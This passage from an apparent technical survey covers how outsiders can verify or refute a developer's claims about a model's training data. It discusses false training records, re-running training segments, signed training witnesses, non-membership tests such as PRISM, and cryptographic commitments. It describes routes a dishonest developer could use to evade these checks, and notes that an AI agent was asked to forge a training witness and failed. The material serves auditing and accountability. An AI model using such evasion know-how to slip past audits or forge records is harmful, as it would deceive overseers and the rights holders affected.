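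The test has already revealed what looks like a false record, presumably an honest mistake. EleutherAI reported training one version of Pythia 2.8B on a copy of the Pile with the duplicates removed, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that it was trained on the ordinary Pile.

As with a planted string, the p-value is valid only if the developer fixed the order before training. Deriving the order from a hash makes cheating much harder, but the developer could still try many 32-bit numbers. About 4 billion tries would produce, on average, one p-value near 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ by luck. The verifier should therefore either require a much smaller p-value or choose the number instead of the developer.

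The test also provides little information about individual documents. If a tenth of the listed documents were never used, the correlation would fall by only about a tenth, and the verifier wouldn't know what correlation to expect if the list were accurate.

### Data missing from the record

Even a perfect match between the model and its record does not rule out a second, secret collection, because the verifier cannot score documents it does not know about. *OVIG* (2026) similarly points out that checks based on a model's final behaviour or on traces of its data do not establish that a provider followed the declared training process.

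Choi and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding undeclared data to single segments of the GPT-2 run. The memorization test showed no difference even when they added 50% more text from the same source. But the extra training moved the weights further than usual, so the size of the change between checkpoints revealed the addition. An addition of only 5% was also noticeable when it was code from GitHub instead of web text.

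This measure needs a normal segment for comparison. If the developer added data throughout the run, every change would be larger and none would stand out, so the verifier would have to re-run some segments to learn how large a normal change is. A modest addition to a few segments could go undetected by all of these checks. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which may involve very little data.

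Another way to look for a large addition, proposed by Baker and colleagues, is to estimate how much computation the developer's chips did and check that the declared training accounts for nearly all of it. But chips can run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their peak speed, depending on the task, so the estimate would be too rough to reveal a few thousand extra documents.

### Re-running parts of the training

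Re-running a segment of training is a more direct test. The verifier loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment, trains on the declared data with the declared code, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Undeclared data would make the two differ. Scher and Thiergart note that re-running can verify practically every property of a training run, including the model's architecture and training settings, if both sides trust the data centre that does the re-run.

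Re-running everything would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier takes a random sample. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give the chance that a false record passes. If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs k of them:

probability of passing ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, the verifier needs:

| Share of segments that are false | Segments to re-run |
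|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers apply if the run is long enough that the verifier samples only a small fraction of its segments, and if a false segment always fails when the verifier re-runs it.

Re-running a random sample of training segments is likely to expose a record that is largely invented, but it can easily miss a small addition. If a run has 1,000 segments and the developer added secret data to one, re-running 29 would use 2.9% of the training compute and have a 2.9% chance of including that segment. The verifier must also choose the segments after the developer has published hashes of every checkpoint, and confirm that each segment starts from the weights the previous one ended with.

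Nguyen and colleagues tested this on small networks with up to 500,000 parameters. When 10% of the training had never taken place, 31% to 49% of the false records passed a check of ten segments, against a theoretical limit of 35%. The excess was mostly due to chance in which segments were drawn. They also tried to detect these records from statistics the trainer reported for each update, such as the size of the change in the weights. No method did much better than chance (AUCs were at most 0.56), because a dishonest trainer can copy the statistics from genuine training.

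Even an honestly reported segment of training may not give exactly the same result when re-run. Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. The verifier therefore has to tolerate some discrepancy, and that tolerance could also hide a small alteration. For one kind of network, Nguyen and colleagues set tolerances ranging from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during the segment.

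In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the discrepancy by fixing the order of every calculation. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and published all the data, a checkpoint every 100 updates and a hash of the model's state after each update. Anyone can repeat an update on a single ordinary computer and get exactly the same result, so the hashes would differ if the original update had used even one undeclared document. The run had roughly 85,000 updates, and Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will together check all of them.

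Exactness made training about five times slower than with ordinary optimized code on the same 48 chips, or nearly seven times slower with the hashing included. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a way to reproduce a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor without changing the training code, provided the verifier knows which type of GPU the developer used. In the paper's tests, the method matched the GPU's results for every large matrix multiplication, but a training run also includes other kinds of calculation.

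### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma designed a system that checks training while it happens. It produces a "witness", a chain of signed records, one for each update. Each record contains hashes of the data and short fingerprints of the model's weights and optimizer state before and after the update. The optimizer state is a set of running averages that the training program uses to calculate the next change to the weights. The fingerprints after one update have to match those before the next, so the developer can't add extra training between two records.

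The system then repeats about 1% of the updates, using the declared data and code, and compares the results with the recorded fingerprints. It decides whether to check an update only after recording the result, so the developer cannot behave honestly just when a check is coming. If each altered update has a 1% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.99ᵏ

This is about 10% for 10 altered updates, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

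A verifier can also check whether the developer used a particular text. The witness includes a hash of every run of L consecutive tokens in the data, where L is fixed. The verifier hashes the text in the same way and looks for matches. A match supports a claim that the developer included the text, and finding no match supports a claim that it did not. Only exact matches count, so the check would miss a paraphrase or a copy with a small change in every run of L tokens.

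Liu and Sharma report that their method almost certainly detects added, removed or substituted data at any amount large enough to poison a model, while the method of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect additions. However, Liu and Sharma's experiments spread the altered sequences evenly across the run. The formula above implies that the same amount of data packed into ten updates would go undetected about 90% of the time. The proven guarantee is also much weaker if someone edits a few weights directly in a way that preserves the fingerprint, because repeating an update then checks only one randomly chosen weight.

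The system is fast enough for real use. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters trained on two GPUs, it increased running time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Full cryptographic proofs of training would require less trust, but Liu and Sharma cite one system that takes just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

The speed depends on a strong assumption that the developer can't extract the signing keys or change the behaviour of the program that signs the records. That program runs on the developer's own computer, and its code is scrambled to hide the keys. Liu and Sharma call their protection against tampering through Python, the language of the training code, "best-effort", and they haven't commissioned a full security audit. They asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to forge a witness, and it failed after eight hours. A state or a large company could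 try much harder. Running the signing program in an enclave would probably be safer, since the hardware would protect the keys, but the experiments did not include one.

The verifier also needs the model's initial weights and optimizer state, and has to assume that they contain no hidden training. The verifier can check this easily if the weights began as random numbers from an agreed seed. If the developer started from an existing model, the witness covers only the later training, so a claim that the developer never used a dataset would also need a witness for the earlier model.

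## Testing the claim that a dataset was not used

A developer that denies using a dataset is asserting the null hypothesis of nearly every test described so far. A negative result therefore supports the denial more strongly when the test has more power, meaning a higher probability of detecting the dataset if it was used.

A negative result multiplies the odds that the developer used the data by:

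(1 − power) / (1 − FPR)

Suppose a verifier initially thinks that use and non-use are equally likely. A negative result from a test with 80% power and a 5% FPR multiplies the odds of use by 0.2 / 0.95, or 0.21, which lowers the probability of use from 50% to 17%. A positive result would have raised it to 94%. For the plain reference ratio on a single document, with a TPR of 3.8% at a 1% FPR, a negative result lowers the probability only to 49%.

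A threshold strict enough to protect developers from false accusations is a poor one for clearing them, because the test misses more cases of actual use. With 13 matched pairs and the OLMo 2 effect size, cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% cuts the power from about 80% to 30%. A negative result then leaves a 41% probability that the dataset was used.

A high p-value is also unreliable evidence that a dataset was not used, because a model that trained on the dataset can have a higher p-value than one that did not. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 410M further on several small datasets, then ran the dataset inference method of Maini and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.05, the method failed to detect training on three of the five datasets they checked. On medical texts from PubMed, the p-value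 was 0.78 for the model that had trained on them and 0.60 for the original model, which had not.

### Testing against a stated margin

No statistical test can show that a developer used none of a collection, because using one document out of thousands would barely change the scores. But a verifier can test a bounded claim, such as "the developer used less than 10% of this collection". The verifier swaps the hypotheses, so that the null hypothesis is that the developer used at least 10%, and rejects it only if the scores are clearly lower than that much use would produce. Medical researchers use the same design to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one.

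As in the earlier sample-size formula, δ is the average effect of training and σ the standard deviation of the differences within matched pairs. If the developer used a fraction f of the collection, the average difference across all the pairs is roughly f × δ. The verifier calculates a 95% upper limit on the fraction used:

upper limit = (average difference + 1.645 × σ / √n) / δ

If this is below the margin m, the verifier accepts the bounded claim. A developer that used exactly the margin would pass 5% of the time. For a developer that used nothing to pass 80% of the time, the same formula applies with m × d in place of d:

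n ≈ 6.19 / (m × d)²

With the OLMo 2 effect sizes for a single exposure, this gives:

| Claim to support | Pairs with the exact counterfactual (d = 0.71) | Pairs with the checkpoint from before the final stage (d = 0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than all of it was used | 13 | 85 |
| Less than 50% | 50 | 340 |
| Less than 10% | 1,230 | 8,500 |
| Less than 1% | 123,000 | 850,000 |

Suppose a verifier has 1,230 pairs. The standard error is then 0.0309 / √1,230, or 0.00088 nats per token. If the average difference is 0.0004, the upper limit on the share of the dataset used is 8.4%, and the verifier can say that the developer used less than 10%. If the average difference is 0.0010, the limit is 11.1%, so the verifier can't rule out 10%, even though the result doesn't show that the developer used any of the dataset (p = 0.13). With only 13 pairs, the upper limit would be 64% even if the average difference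 were zero.

The size of the collection also limits how small a margin can be tested. The market research firm has 1,000 published reports, and with a matched partner for each, the smallest margin it could test with 80% power is about 11%, or 111 reports. For a collection of 100,000 documents, the smallest margin is about 1.1%, or 1,100 documents. A larger collection therefore allows a smaller percentage, but more documents could have been used without detection. A developer that had accidentally used a few of the documents would find the test harder to pass. If it had used 5% of them, it would need about 4,900 pairs to show that the share was below 10%.

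All of these figures depend on δ. An average difference of 0.0022 could mean that the developer used a tenth of the collection once, late in training, or that it used the whole collection in a way that left a tenth of the usual trace. The test limits only the product f × δ, so the verifier has to get δ from somewhere else. The best source would be documents of the same kind that entered training in the way the parties are disputing. The developer could name some, as it does in the framework of Niu and colleagues, but it would have an incentive to name documents with an unusually strong trace, which would raise δ and make the limit on f look tighter than it is.

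### Missing comparison documents and bias

Many published collections have no comparable held-out set. For example, a newspaper may have put its whole archive online, or the owner of a benchmark may have released every question. Zhang and colleagues point out that an outsider also can't retrain the model with the data left out. Shetty and colleagues note that an outsider generally doesn't know of any members from the same distribution to compare the suspect documents with.

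Any held-out set has to match the collection very closely, because using 10% of the collection raises the average by only 0.0022 nats per token, and using 1% raises it by 0.00022. In the OLMo 2 experiment, two groups of arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted gained 0.0421 and 0.0440 from spillover. The 0.0019 difference may be partly chance, but it is nearly as large as the increase from using 10% of a collection.

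Bias can help a false exclusion claim pass the test if it raises the scores of the held-out documents. Suppose the firm's unreleased reports are newer than its published ones, and the developer trained on a lot of recent business news. Spillover might then raise the unreleased reports' scores by 0.0022 more than the published reports' scores, which would exactly hide the use of 10% of the published reports. With 1,230 pairs, a developer that had used 10% would pass 80% of the time instead of 5%. With 5,000 pairs, it would pass more than 99.9% of the time, because adding pairs reduces random error but not bias.

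### How PRISM works

Shetty and colleagues, who work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, designed a test for non-membership that needs no held-out documents. They call it PRISM. It relies on the fact that language models tend to agree about which documents are hard to predict. Training on the documents disturbs a model's ranking, so the model should agree less with one that has never seen them. The test works as follows:

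1. The verifier picks a reference model that did not train on the dataset, for example because its developer released it before the dataset existed.
2. The verifier trains a copy of the reference model on the dataset, and at the same time trains the copy to imitate the tested model's predictions. The copy stands in for the tested model as it would be if it had trained on the data.
3. The verifier computes the Min-K%++ score of every document under all three models.
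4. The verifier calculates two rank correlations, one between the tested model and the clean reference and one between the tested model and the trained copy. The test statistic is the first minus the second.
5. To get a p-value, the verifier draws 10,000 random samples of the documents, with replacement, and counts how often the difference is zero or negative.

The null hypothesis is that the tested model agrees with the trained copy at least as well as with the clean reference. If the p-value is below 0.05, the test accepts the developer's claim that the dataset was not used. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Both the Min-K%++ score and the imitation in step 2 require the tested model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which an enclave can supply.

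The experiments used eight datasets of 359 to 990 short documents, including emails, court opinions and Reddit posts. The tested models were four ordinary Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and a version of the smallest whose training continued for another 6 billion tokens that included the eight datasets. These are some of the results:

| Documents | Tested model | Trained on them? | Correlation with clean reference | Correlation with trained copy | p-value |
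|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Pythia 410M | No | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.0001 |
| arXiv | Pythia 410M, continued | Yes | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| PubMed | Pythia 410M | No | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.0001 |
| PubMed | Pythia 410M, continued | Yes | 0.33 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

PRISM supported the claim that a dataset was not used in all 32 cases for the four ordinary models, with p-values of 0.0002 or less. It never supported that claim for a dataset the continued model had trained on. The p-values were unstable only with fewer than 150 documents.

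Training on text unrelated to the eight datasets had also changed the continued model, since most of its 6 billion extra tokens came from sources such as patents, government publications and textbooks. To check whether this alone would make the test fail, Shetty and colleagues held back part of each dataset from training and ran PRISM on that part. PRISM correctly found that the model had not been trained on the held-back texts for seven of the eight datasets. The exception was PubMed, where the p-value was 0.84. The other p-values ranged from 0.0001 to 0.03, so the extra training had weakened the evidence of non-membership for some datasets.

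### How often PRISM clears a developer wrongly

The test wrongly cleared no model in the eight cases, but its true error rate could still be as high as 31%. Shetty and colleagues also chose the balance between imitation and ordinary training partly so that the test would not clear this same continued model. They tuned that balance on a Wikipedia dataset outside the eight, but a verifier testing a commercial model usually could not do the same, because they would have no version of the model known to have trained on the data.

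PRISM's results depend heavily on the reference model. The results above for the continued model mostly used a reference with 1 billion parameters. With references of 70 million and 160 million parameters, PRISM wrongly cleared the continued model in six of eight cases, which Shetty and colleagues attribute to the smaller models' limited capacity. This is a concern for tests of frontier models, because the available clean references may be far smaller than the tested model. However, PRISM correctly cleared the 6.9-billion-parameter model with a reference of only 410 million parameters.

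The correlations show a more basic problem. If training on a dataset always made the model agree more with the trained copy, the difference would be negative for all eight datasets that the continued model had trained on. It was positive for five of them, including arXiv. Only the small samples kept the test from clearing the model in those cases. The arXiv result came from 500 papers. If the same difference had held with about 950, the p-value would have fallen below 0.05 and PRISM would have cleared a model that had trained on the papers. A larger sample could therefore make a wrong clearance more likely.

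Light exposure makes this worse. PRISM uses only the ranking of the documents, so if training raised every score by the same amount, it would detect nothing. What matters is how unevenly training moves the scores. If r is the spread of those movements relative to the original spread between documents, and the two are independent, then roughly:

new correlation = old correlation / √(1 + r²)

The fall in correlation from 0.82 to 0.45 on arXiv papers implies an r of about 1.5, so the continued training shifted the papers' scores by more than they had originally differed from one another. Each update used only about 20,000 tokens (40 sequences of up to 512 tokens), compared with 2.1 million in the OLMo 2 stage, so one document had far more influence. If a single exposure in a large run gave an r of 0.1, the correlation would fall only to 0.816. The tested model's scores would still agree much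 more with the clean reference's than with the trained copy's, and PRISM would clear the developer almost every time.

The null hypothesis covers heavy use at best, so the 5% limit on wrong clearances does not apply to a developer that used the data lightly. Partial use causes the same problem, and Shetty and colleagues state that PRISM assumes a developer used either all of a dataset or none of it.

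A margin could fix some of this. The developer could lightly train copies of its model on the data inside the enclave, and the parties could set the threshold at the smallest difference in correlations that those copies produce. But this training would be recent, and the developer can't easily reproduce the faint trace of a dataset that the model was trained on trillions of tokens earlier.

### Why a used dataset may leave little trace

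A document's effect on the model fades as training continues. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues found that the effect fell to 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The longest of these intervals covers about 34 billion tokens. The main training stage, which came before the experiment, was over 100 times longer, and nobody has measured how much of a single early document's effect remains after it. If the effect had faded to a fifth of the size assumed in the table of margins, ruling out 10% use would take about 31,000 pairs instead of 1,230.

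Rewording has a similar effect. In the OLMo 2 experiment, a change of file format left only about 35% of the trace. At that strength, and with the same spread, the 10% margin requires roughly 10,000 pairs. A paraphrase shares less wording with the original than a reformatted copy does, so its trace on the original text is probably even weaker.

Developers often train on text that another model generated, and that text can include content from documents the developers never used. One subset of Cosmopedia, a public dataset of synthetic text, contains over 10 million pieces generated from excerpts of web pages. A developer that trained on these could truthfully deny training on the pages, though its model may have learned much of their content. A developer that trained on answers from another company's assistant might not know which documents those answers were based on.

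*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer could also deliberately weaken the signal these tests rely on while its model kept what it had learned. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence that a dataset was not used when the developer has a motive to hide its use.

### Limits on proving that data was absent

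Even a perfect test of a model's weights could not prove that a dataset was not used. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied developers' claims to have removed someone's data from a model, as privacy law may require. They showed that two datasets with no data in common can produce the same weights, to the precision at which a computer stores them. They compared training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the finished castle whose brick is in it.

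A log of the training run does not prove that a dataset was unused either. Verifiers have to allow for small rounding differences when they re-run a logged step, and Thudi and colleagues show that within such a tolerance a log can match a model's checkpoints without listing all the data that produced them. They conclude that a developer can give an auditor evidence that data has been removed only by showing that it followed a particular procedure designed for outside inspection.

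This result rules out formal proof but not evidence, because one possible training history may be more likely than another. The result matters most for logs that a developer could write after training. If the developer had fixed the data and its order in advance, as Choi and colleagues propose, it could not later choose which documents to list for each step. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) suggests that statistical tests on the listed batches could also expose substitutions.

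*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), which first appeared as *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*, is about whether anyone can prove that training logs are secure against forgery. The answer matters for any exclusion claim that relies on a log, but despite its original title, the paper does not offer a theorem about excluded data.

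### Searching a committed record

Instead of looking for traces of a dataset in the model, the verifier can search the training data itself if the developer commits to a complete record of it, for instance by publishing a hash. A document used once, at the start of training, is then as easy to find as one used a thousand times.

The search supports an exclusion claim only if the record covers everything used to train the tested weights, including data from later stages of training and from any earlier model the developer started from. Searching the whole record is feasible even for a very large model. If 50 trillion tokens take up about 200 terabytes, 100 machines each reading a gigabyte per second could read them all in just over half an hour.

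Cryptography can show that an item is absent from a dataset without revealing the data. *PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the items in a dataset into a single hash that the developer publishes. An item's hash determines which branch of the tree it belongs on. To prove that an item is absent, the developer reveals just enough hashes to show that this branch is empty. The proof for 1,000 images that were not in a dataset of 50,000 contained 7,163 hashes, or about 229 kilobytes, and took 53 milliseconds to verify.

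In this scheme, a trusted body such as a government agency first confirms that the model was trained on the committed dataset. Copyright owners can then make their own queries with little computation. The reported measurements cover only these queries, though, and proving how the model was trained is far harder. The queries also detect only exact copies, because changing a single pixel or letter produces a different hash.

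*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a more flexible system called ZkAudit. The developer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that the weights came from training on that dataset. Auditors can then ask for the result of any function of the hidden data, such as a search for near-copies. An enclave that holds the data could run the same search with much less computation, but the verifier would have to trust the hardware.

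The parties still have to decide how much overlap counts as a match. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4 for contamination, while Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. A short match length flags stock phrases and popular quotations, and a long one misses lightly edited copies. Liu and colleagues, who retrained models after deleting texts from their data, found no single length that worked well.

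An exact search and a test of the model can disagree even when both are correct. This can happen when the developer trained only on a near-copy, like those Liu and colleagues studied in news articles.

Completeness is the hardest condition to check. The firm's 1,000 reports, at 4,096 tokens each, would fill about two updates of the size used in the OLMo 2 stage. If a developer left those updates out of its record, a system like that of Liu and Sharma, which re-runs 1% of updates, would have about a 2% chance of detecting the omission. A test on 1,000 matched pairs would detect the use almost every time, provided the single exposure left the usual trace and the firm had suitable unreleased reports. The record is more useful for documents that left too faint a trace or have no held-out match.

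### Absence of a dataset and absence of knowledge

A model can learn what is in a dataset even when its developer did exclude that dataset from training, as the model in the Harry Potter example learned about the books from reviews and fan sites. Liu and colleagues found that models retrained without certain passages could still complete many of them. They argued that definitions based on overlapping text ignore other information that reaches the model, including what its developers knew when they assembled the data.

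The kind of absence that matters depends on why someone is asking. A publisher enforcing a licence may care only whether the developer copied its files, while a regulator worried about biological weapons cares what the model can do. If a developer left out a set of hazardous papers but kept textbooks and review articles that explain the same methods, its exclusion claim would be true, but the regulator would learn little from it. Asking the model questions about those methods would be more informative, though a wrong answer could also mean that the questions failed to elicit information the model had learned.

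Benchmark owners may need both kinds of evidence. A developer could keep every test question out of its training data but include forum threads in which people discuss the answers. A search for the questions would find nothing, but the model's score would overstate its ability.
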